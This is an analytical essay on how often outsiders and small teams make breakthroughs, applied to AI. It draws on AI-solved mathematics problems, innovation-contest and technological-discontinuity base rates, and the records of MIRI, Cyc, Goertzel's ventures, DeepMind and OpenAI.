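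These numbers could mean either that mathematicians had missed solutions within human reach or that the problems were too hard until a much stronger tool arrived. Some evidence favours the first explanation. In *Proofs and Prompts' 100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Anybody could have read his papers, but no human had applied the trick to those problems. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was also working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo says the 940-page draft is far from ready, but if it can be repaired, the problem was within reach of one determined person.

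Even so, knowing in 2020 that mathematicians had missed many such combinations would not have helped a newcomer much, because there are a vast number of ways to combine known tricks with open problems and nearly all of them fail. Mathematics was therefore a fairly efficient field until some people got a tool that could try thousands of combinations. The same could happen to AI research.

### Who could reach it

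Most people who had that tool worked at the companies that built it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which he posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The public had no access to that model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Alpöge also used internal Claude models, according to djbinder.

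The calculations were often cheap. In the summer OpenAI solved ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes this to be the cost of each solution and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

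Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's much larger release in October contained 372 results, some of them only for special cases, from about 4,000 problems. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per result (4,000 / 372), or between $1,100 and $11,000. Many individuals could afford that, but they couldn't buy access to the model. By the time a company sells access to a new model, it may already have tried it on thousands of the best-known problems, leaving outsiders with the problems that remain.

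The most famous problems needed more than this. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that they can. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), on the blog Grey Enlightenment, argues that no individual could have afforded the Riemann proof either. This is plausible, but it is unproven because Alpöge hadn't disclosed how much computing he used.

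Navier–Stokes is also the closest example of a race between a small team and a large company. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set agents running an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started.

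The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI knew from the rumours that a solution probably existed, which helps when choosing what to work on. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. The company told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. The pair did succeed, publishing their own results in a hurry and announcing a stronger solution in November. Two people had found what a mature field had missed, though one of them worked for Anthropic. OpenAI, a much richer rival, caught up less than a week after hearing that there was something to find.

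## How often newcomers win and how often progress jumps

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board in charge of the prize, thought only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) tell this story in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* and then measure how well modern outsiders have done in similar contests.

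Harrison's clock and the race over Navier–Stokes are each a single case. Someone judging an outside AI group needs two base rates: how often newcomers solve problems that established researchers couldn't, and how often a technology jumps far ahead of its earlier trend. Nobody has good figures for AI, but researchers have estimated both in other fields.

### Problems that companies couldn't solve

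InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, whose own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. The median prize was $25,000. Anyone could register, and up to 80,000 people had. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%. That was a good result for the firms, but each solver's odds of winning were much lower. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem description, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. That is about one in 250 of those who opened a description, and one in 17 of those who submitted a solution.

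Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked solvers to rate how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This small effect comes from 320 survey responses, only 39 of them from winners, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Women were 23% more likely to win than men, which the researchers attribute to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment and the different perspective this gave them.

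Few of these solvers were amateurs. In the survey, 65% had a PhD and another 19% had some other advanced degree. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. The typical winner was a trained scientist who brought a known method to a neighbouring field and spent about 112 hours on the problem, compared with 33 for the losers. The firms had also chosen the problems and specified what would count as a solution. An outside AI group usually has to choose its own problem and decide what would count as solving it, and may work for years before it finds out whether it chose well.

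### What happens when a star dies

Established scientists can also keep newcomers out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 leading American life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper a scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the death, an algorithm collected other articles on closely related topics, and the researchers treated each collection as a subfield. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

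Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in that scientist's subfield, while articles by everyone else increased by 8.6% on average. An unusually large share of these extra articles became highly cited. Much of the new work came from people in other fields rather than the star's direct competitors.

The prospect of challenging someone so eminent was apparently enough to deter these outsiders. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a star died, though, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators had influence over funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered only subfields that were relatively open to ideas from outside.

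This is some of the best evidence for the argument from incompetence, since it suggests that respected people delay good work by others. But the effect is modest, and these outsiders came from nearby fields. The subfields are tiny, and one, about how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. Azoulay and colleagues could identify an author only if that person taught at an American medical school or had a grant from the National Institutes of Health. They also advise against applying their results to fields that work differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work. The most expensive AI research now looks more like particle physics in this respect.

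### The dispute over small teams

People who favour small groups often cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, who analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index, which assumes that if a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers will cite it without citing the work it was based on. Let *A* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite only its references. Then

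D = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*),

which runs from −1 for a paper that purely develops earlier work to +1 for one that purely displaces it. Small teams scored higher than large ones.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that this is mostly an artefact of how many references a paper has. Large teams cite more references, which lowers their D. For example, suppose a paper has *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *C* = 6, so that D = 6/20 = 0.3. Now suppose it had also cited a few more standard references. Three of the ten papers in *A* cite one of these, so they move to *B*, and ten more papers that cite only the references join *C*. D falls to (7 − 7)/30 = 0, although the discovery is the same.

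Huang and Xie randomly deleted references in a set of 47 million papers until teams of every size had similar reference lists, and large teams then scored higher than small ones. They also proposed an index, 1D, which averages the scores calculated against each reference separately. On this index, single authors average 0.19 and teams of ten or more average 0.25.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also worked on the 2019 study. Their main example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium atoms, shortly after another team had produced one in rubidium. The paper built directly on the earlier result, and the original index gives it −0.55. The new index gives it +0.61, because most of its references are rarely cited papers, which dominate the average. In a sample of 9.4 million articles,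 they found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work when they compared papers with equally long reference lists. This shows that large teams develop science, as the 2019 title claims, but it's weaker evidence for the title's other claim, that small teams disrupt it.

In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, a third team (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight such indices on 10.7 million papers. One test measured how often an index ranked a paper linked to a major prize or honour above an ordinary one. The original index did so 47% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance, and 1D did so 88% of the time. Counting citations did better than either, at 95%. The new index also rated review articles, which summarize other people's work, as more disruptive than original research. None of the eight passed both of the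 team's main tests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are a poor standard here, since a prize-winning paper can be important without displacing anything.

For now, neither small nor large teams can be assumed to have a general advantage. Even the original small-team result would have been only modest support for a claim about outsiders. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, say that the index captures relative innovation, as when light bulbs replaced candles, and a paper can displace its main predecessor without being a large advance. A small team may also be made up of insiders, such as three professors at a famous university.

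The index also matters for the popular claim that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends that claim by listing many studies that found a decline. In one study of more than six million American patents, the citation index fell steadily, while a measure based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy. The size of the decline may therefore depend on the measure.

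### New ideas in large fields

Johan Chu and James Evans studied how a field's size affects its progress in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), an analysis of 90 million papers. They found that as a field publishes more, each new paper tends to get a smaller share of the field's attention, and the best-known papers keep their position. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, calls this ossification and adds that the number of papers in most disciplines has grown about sixteenfold in fifty years.

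If this holds for AI, the field is probably overlooking more good ideas than it did when it was small. Outsiders may have more to find, but they will also have more trouble getting anyone to read their good work. Citations measure attention rather than truth. AI has a partial remedy that immunology often lacks, because a program that does much better than others on a well-known test gets noticed, whoever wrote it.

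### The failures nobody counts

All these studies start from work that left a record. InnoCentive's figures are especially useful because it also recorded the people who lost. A group that spends five years on a new approach to AI and gives up usually publishes little, so studies of outsiders don't include it.

A common mistake is to infer outsiders' chances of success from their share of breakthroughs without knowing how many outsiders tried. Suppose 1,000 outside groups each have a 2% chance of a breakthrough, and 100 established groups each have a 10% chance. On average, the outsiders make 20 breakthroughs and the established groups make 10. Two-thirds of the breakthroughs then come from outsiders, even though each outside group was only a fifth as likely to succeed as an established one.

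James Evans co-wrote both the 2019 study and the one on large fields. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he recommends that funders pay for many small, largely disconnected projects, as a venture capitalist would, and warns that "Most things are going to fail". This is sensible advice for a funder who can back fifty groups, but it doesn't address whether to believe any one of them.

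### How often technology jumps

The other base rate comes mainly from AI Impacts, a project that researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, started. It measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. For a record that has been rising in a straight line,

size of jump = (new record − record expected from the trend) / yearly gain before the jump.

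If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then came in 250 units above the trend, the jump would equal 125 years of progress at the previous rate. For trends that grow by a percentage each year, the researchers do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale. They call a jump of more than ten years a substantial discontinuity and one of more than 100 years a large one.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends, from building heights to chess program performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 63 events that produced 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate. For instance, AI Impacts (2015) scores Columbus's second voyage as 1,465 years of progress in carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Grace therefore also judged which discontinuities were robust,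 meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity.

| Event | What jumped | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Egyptian state |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and a large company |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | The businessman Cyrus Field and his investors |
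| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | Field again, with new companies |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | German military |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Two airmen in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Public authority |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | US government |
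| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | Soviet government |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | Small university teams |

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one such jump, though some of the trends cover thousands of years. Jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

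These rates are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Discover magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for each strong example. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so averaging over much longer histories may understate the modern rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without first looking for jumps and still found a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right starting estimate for AI might be as low as 5%. He knew of nothing ahead in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and people had already been working on AI for 60 years. He also pointed out that predicting a jump right around human-level intelligence is more specific than predicting a jump at some point along the way.

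The two AI trends in the study were smooth. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess progressed so evenly that one program from 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

### What kind of jump, and whose?

Several of the ten jumps were much less useful than they look. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend for features of a product, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Designers can often achieve an extreme result on one feature by sacrificing others. A small AI group that reports an extraordinary score on a single test may likewise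 have sacrificed performance elsewhere.

The superconductor is the best example in the list of a small research group making a breakthrough. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, working at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found one near that limit in a ceramic, a material few people would have tried. The next year, teams at the universities of Houston and Alabama made a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin. These groups succeeded without a giant budget and against what most of the field believed, but they were all professional physicists with laboratories, and they didn't stay ahead for long. Others rushed in, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

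In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a change coincided with a jump. If an outside group made a jump in AI, everyone who could copy it would most likely make rapid progress afterward.

Brunel and Field show that one stubborn person can sometimes speed up progress by years. Grace thinks Field may have helped fast transatlantic communication arrive sooner, because he kept raising money after repeated failures. But both men ran large projects. Laying a cable across an ocean took thousands of tons of material and some of the largest ships in the world.

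### The aeroplane and the reactor

The Wright brothers are probably the most popular example of outsiders who made a leap. They were a small, capable team that clearly beat an elite one. They ran a bicycle business and spent about $1,000 on their experiments. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903.

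Whether the first powered aeroplane flight was a jump depends on what you measure. It was a jump in capability, because no heavier-than-air machine had carried a person under its own power before. But the aeroplane's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculates that even if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes improved for another 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, at about four times the speed of the best liners. That crossing is a jump of 351 years in the AI Impacts data. Much of the progress behind it came from a growing industry and a world war, and the aeroplane that made the crossing was a bomber.

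The first nuclear reactor also involved a threshold. Here *k* is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that go on to split another. As in Yudkowsky's calculations about self-improvement, the process runs away only when *k* is above 1. Enrico Fermi's first test pile in 1941 had a *k* of about 0.87. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, his team reached about 1.0006, and the reaction began doubling every couple of minutes. Fermi knew almost exactly when this would happen because he had been measuring *k*, whereas someone watching only the power output would have seen nothing for years and then sudden growth.

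As Yudkowsky argued, a future AI could cross a threshold like the first nuclear reactor's, but the reactor is weak evidence that outsiders will get there first. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction almost alone in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, was calling atomic power "moonshine". But Szilard didn't know which element would work, and other scientists discovered fission five years later. Building the reactor took a Nobel laureate, government money and tens of thousands of graphite blocks.

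Even the atomic bomb is a disputable example of a jump. Over a thousand years, earlier explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Per dollar, they were not clearly better than ordinary explosives. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a commenter objects that people chose the cost measure to make the jump disappear, and that what matters is that physics allows such a weapon at all. The point about physics seems right for judging how dangerous a technology could become, but cost is more relevant to forecasting who will build it.

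### Ideas that came late

Byrnes's short list of inventions that could have come much earlier includes the torpedo bat, wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that people can overlook a valuable idea for years, which is different from a jump in a trend.

Bernard Sadow, an executive at a luggage company, put wheels on a suitcase in 1970, and several department stores turned him down. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the version most travellers use today, with a long handle and two wheels, in 1987. Aaron Leanhardt, a physicist who had gone to work for the New York Yankees, developed the torpedo bat in the 2020s. It is a baseball bat whose thickest part is closer to the handle, where many players hit the ball. It needed no new technology, and the rules already allowed it. Other teams were ordering their own within days of the Yankees hitting nine home runs in a game in March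 2025. Bitcoin's unknown inventor published the design in 2008, when most of its components were at least ten years old.

Baseball teams and luggage makers had plenty of reason to find these ideas, so the examples are fair evidence that competition can leave good ideas undiscovered. Most of the inventors had some connection to the industry, like the winners on InnoCentive, and each idea was easy to try. If AI research has an equivalent, it is probably something a few people can test in an afternoon and rivals can test the next. We can't estimate a success rate from three good examples, because nobody has counted how many such ideas exist or how many people spent years on ones that didn't work.

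### Putting the two rates together

Outsiders may make a larger or smaller share of large jumps than the 29.5% of hard problems they solve, because that figure comes from ordinary industrial problems that somebody had already defined. If a large jump has a 1% chance per decade, multiplying the two rates gives about a 0.3% chance of a jump by outsiders, but the true chance could be higher or lower.

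A better method is to look only at jumps and check who made them. Small research teams made one of the ten in the AI Impacts list. A generous count, which adds the two airmen's jump, Brunel's ship and both of Field's cables, comes to five. If a trend has a 1% chance of a jump per decade, the chance of a jump by a small group or a determined individual is between 0.1% and 0.5% per decade. This estimate rests on only ten cases, and hardly any of these people were outsiders with no standing.

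Even this average doesn't show that the two rates are correlated. Both are high in a neglected field, where large discoveries are more likely to remain and newcomers face fewer rivals, and, if Christiano's model is right, both are low in a crowded field. To see how much this matters, using invented numbers, suppose one field in ten is neglected.

| | Chance of a jump per decade | Newcomers' share of jumps | Chance of a jump by newcomers |
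| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected field | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Crowded field | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Average field | 1.9% | 9.5% | 0.545% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.9% × 9.5% = 0.18%, but the true average is three times as high. The 0.18% figure is more than three times too high for a crowded field and far too low for a neglected one. The dependence can also work in the other direction. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles were among the most important jumps on the list, and both needed government money. If the next large jump in AI is also very expensive, newcomers will be less likely to make it than to make jumps in general.

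These are the chances for newcomers as a class. If each field has 25 equally good outside groups, each group has a one in 500 chance per decade in the neglected field and a one in 50,000 chance in the crowded one. A group in the crowded field that was ten times as likely to succeed as its peers would have a one in 5,000 chance, which is still lower than the chance of an average group in the neglected field.

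## The record of outside AI projects

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky described how a few outsiders could build an AI more intelligent than any human. He was about twenty, and he founded the Singularity Institute to carry out the plan. The project would begin with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to make it possible to wipe out humanity soon afterwards.

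Both the argument from incompetence and the argument from neglect appear in the plan. Yudkowsky thought academic AI was still "crippled by the ideologies" of its early decades, and hoped to find better talent among programmers and cognitive scientists. He also counted only one past attempt to design an actual mind, Lenat's program Eurisko, and took comfort in having "no long history of failure to contend with". This defines the field so narrowly that it excludes more than forty years of disappointing AI research.

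He guessed that the institute could run one or two projects on $100,000 to $1 million, with himself as one of at least two developers. With $100 million to $1 billion, it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity", his term for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. At first he thought a private team would be too slow, and wanted open-source volunteers and a new industry to share the work. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private team might manage with fewer resources, because he now understood seed AI better, though from a design document rather than a working program.

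In 2001 the institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a mailing-list message from early that year, Yudkowsky explained that he now expected this so soon partly because he no longer pictured the whole human race building the seed AI by pooling its computers.

The outer limits of this range weren't unusual. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The institute's best guess was shorter, at seven to nine years, and it expected to do the work itself.

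The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began with a programming language called Flare, which it launched in 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could, but programmers never adopted it.

The larger plan had a worse flaw. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute originally tried to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because it assumed such an AI would also be more moral than humans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realizing what it would have done. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, though Yudkowsky still wanted to build AGI, provided it was safe.

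The forecast failed, since 2020 passed without superintelligence and the institute never built a seed AI. This is an imperfect test of what outsiders can do, because the institute had only a few staff in those years and gave up its first plan before finishing it. But its reason for giving up is informative. The institute thought poorly of the experts, yet it later concluded that it had spent its own first two or three years on a mistake that could have killed everyone.

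### MIRI's undisclosed research

By 2013 the institute had become MIRI, and its leaders were less sure that it would build an AGI. Muehlhauser wrote in a discussion of *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* that the most likely route to success did not involve MIRI building most of a friendly AI. He added that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy and building a movement. It was now moving to technical research, partly because it had Yudkowsky.

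Yudkowsky's justification, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), was that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so somebody should do it. The same document contains a guess that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow programs, which nobody would choose if they were designing for safety from the start. MIRI therefore chose an approach that it expected to be slower than the mainstream one, so its record is poor evidence about how fast a small group could go if it cared only about speed.

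MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older mathematical work. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (November 2018), executive director Nate Soares explained that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them. Soares later described the part he was most excited about as a search for new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors.

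MIRI had more money and people for this than the young Singularity Institute did. In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the organization reported three new research staff since its previous fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in the language Haskell. It expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Its 2018 fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, as MIRI reported on its website. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave it $7.7 million, its biggest grant until then. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts the foundation's share of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 at about 60%. If that refers to this grant, MIRI was planning to spend

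$7.7 million / 0.6 ≈ $12.8 million

over the two years, or about $6.4 million a year.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. A lack of money probably wasn't the cause, because MIRI (2020) described its funding as good and held no fundraiser that winter. Its revenue jumped to $25.6 million in 2021, after the project had largely failed, partly because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated several million dollars' worth of that cryptocurrency.

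Five years later, in a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave a personal view that a research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in essentially nothing. That may be a fair description of a long shot, but it is very hard for a donor to assess, because secrecy kept other researchers from checking whether the approach was making progress. Only the people who had chosen the approach could judge it, and they took about three years to conclude that it wasn't working. MIRI (2024) has since put policy and communication ahead of research.

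### Cyc and Ben Goertzel's projects

Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had concluded that the program stopped making progress because it had too little knowledge of the world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He expected that after about ten years of entering statements by hand, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest mostly by reading.

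A consortium of American technology companies paid for Cyc's first decade. Lenat's company, Cycorp, then relied largely on contracts, many from the US government. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work and contained tens of millions of statements. It did useful work for some customers, but it never learned to read well enough to replace the people typing in statements.

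Lenat started as an insider. He had taught at Stanford and won a major prize for young AI researchers, and he came to look like an outsider only as the field moved away from hand-written rules. Cyc's researchers could also work for decades without constantly publishing, a freedom Yudkowsky considered one of MIRI's main advantages. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc as the right kind of project because it accumulated content. He was right that content matters, but today's language models got theirs by training on enormous amounts of text. Most researchers dismissed Cyc's approach, as they once did neural networks, and its supporters persisted for forty years, but this time the majority seems to have been right.

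Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who helped popularize the term AGI, has tried more than once to build AGI. He co-founded a company in 1997, later called Webmind, which hired more than a hundred people and collapsed in 2001, after the dot-com bubble burst. He continued with a smaller company, Novamente, and from 2008 with OpenCog, an open-source project. In 2006 he gave a talk arguing that a good Singularity could be ten years away if people really tried. In December 2017 another of his ventures, SingularityNET, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling cryptocurrency tokens. None of these projects has produced a system that competes with the leading AI models.

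Goertzel has often blamed a lack of money, and that explanation is hard to rule out. Webmind had a large staff for only a few years, and $36 million doesn't buy much computing by current standards. But people with more money looked at the same ideas and invested elsewhere, and so far no result suggests they were wrong.

The two best-known outside groups, Goertzel's AI project and the Singularity Institute, also disagreed with each other. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) reported that a post about his project had drawn hostile comments from people influenced by the institute, although he was one of its advisers. Someone who had lost all faith in mainstream AI by 2010 would still have had to choose between outsiders who each thought the other's approach was badly mistaken.

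### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind grew partly out of these circles. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, when many academics found talk of AGI embarrassing. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. According to an article that Wei Dai cites in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Legg came across the idea of AGI through a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

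The founders expected AGI to take about twenty years, and Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year. This was far more cautious than the institute's guess in 2001. They also expected to learn from the rest of the field. In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play seven Atari games from screen images. It beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The program combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, two subjects that universities had studied for decades.

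Most of DeepMind's researchers came from the same universities. Volodymyr Mnih, the first author, had studied with Hinton, Koray Kavukcuoglu with LeCun, and David Silver with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Google bought the company the next month for between $400 million and $650 million, depending on the press report. In 2018, two years after AlphaGo's victory, DeepMind lost £470 million, more than ninety times MIRI's planned yearly budget.

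OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion, of which donors eventually gave only about $135 million. It hired Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, away from Google as its research director. In 2016 it paid him about $1.9 million, twice what 345 donors gave in MIRI's 2018 fundraiser.

OpenAI did not originally plan to focus on language models, and in its first years it also worked on computer games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Alec Radford, a researcher there without a doctorate, had been training networks to predict text, and in June 2018 he and three colleagues presented the first GPT model. It was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had published a year earlier. After learning to predict the next word in thousands of books, the model needed only a little extra training to do well on many language tasks.

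*Transformer* argues that a university laboratory could have made this breakthrough, because training such a model took only a handful of graphics processors. OpenAI used eight for a month. This is good evidence that a valuable discovery can be within reach of thousands of people, though not all of them missed it. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, a tiny team, showed that a language model of an older type could transfer what it learned to other tasks. The Allen Institute for AI published a related method in February, and Google released its own transformer, BERT, in October. Once the transformer existed, several groups achieved roughly the same results within about a year.

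OpenAI's more unusual bet was that the same kind of model would keep improving if it became enormously larger. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably as models and datasets grew, but much of the field doubted that predicting text on a larger scale would lead to anything like general intelligence. GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations to train, compared with about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ for the first GPT. That is an increase of

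3.1 × 10²³ / 8.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3,700 times

in two years. To pay for work on this scale, OpenAI had set up a profit-making company in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

The established field underestimated an approach, and a younger organization gained a lead by taking it seriously. That supports the first step of the outsiders' argument, and partly the third, since OpenAI did succeed first. It gives much less support to the last step, in which the leader grows quickly before others can copy it. By the end of 2021, DeepMind, the Israeli company AI21, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had all announced language models larger than GPT-3.

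Both organizations were only partly outside groups. They pursued a goal or an approach that most of the field dismissed, but they employed many people the field respected. Their founders found experts who agreed with them and paid those experts well, rather than concluding that the experts were incompetent and working without them. DeepMind also attracted people by letting them work on unfashionable questions, and Transformer reports that it offered more resources, research time and prestige than universities could. Universities had a real weakness here, but only somebody with money could exploit it.

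### Was the bad forecast a youthful mistake?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) used the institute's early forecasts to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Besides the guess of 2008 or 2010, he listed Yudkowsky's prediction that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and his high hopes for Flare. He also quoted Yudkowsky telling potential recruits, by 2005 at the latest, that his unpublished theory of AI might let the project get by with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant.

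Garfinkel was just as critical of Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, including the assumption that the small team would need little computing power. When Hanson pressed him about the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thought this claim needed very strong reasons and that Yudkowsky had given weak ones, such as the small size of the human genome and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. Since then, progress has depended on huge amounts of compute and data, which fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either.

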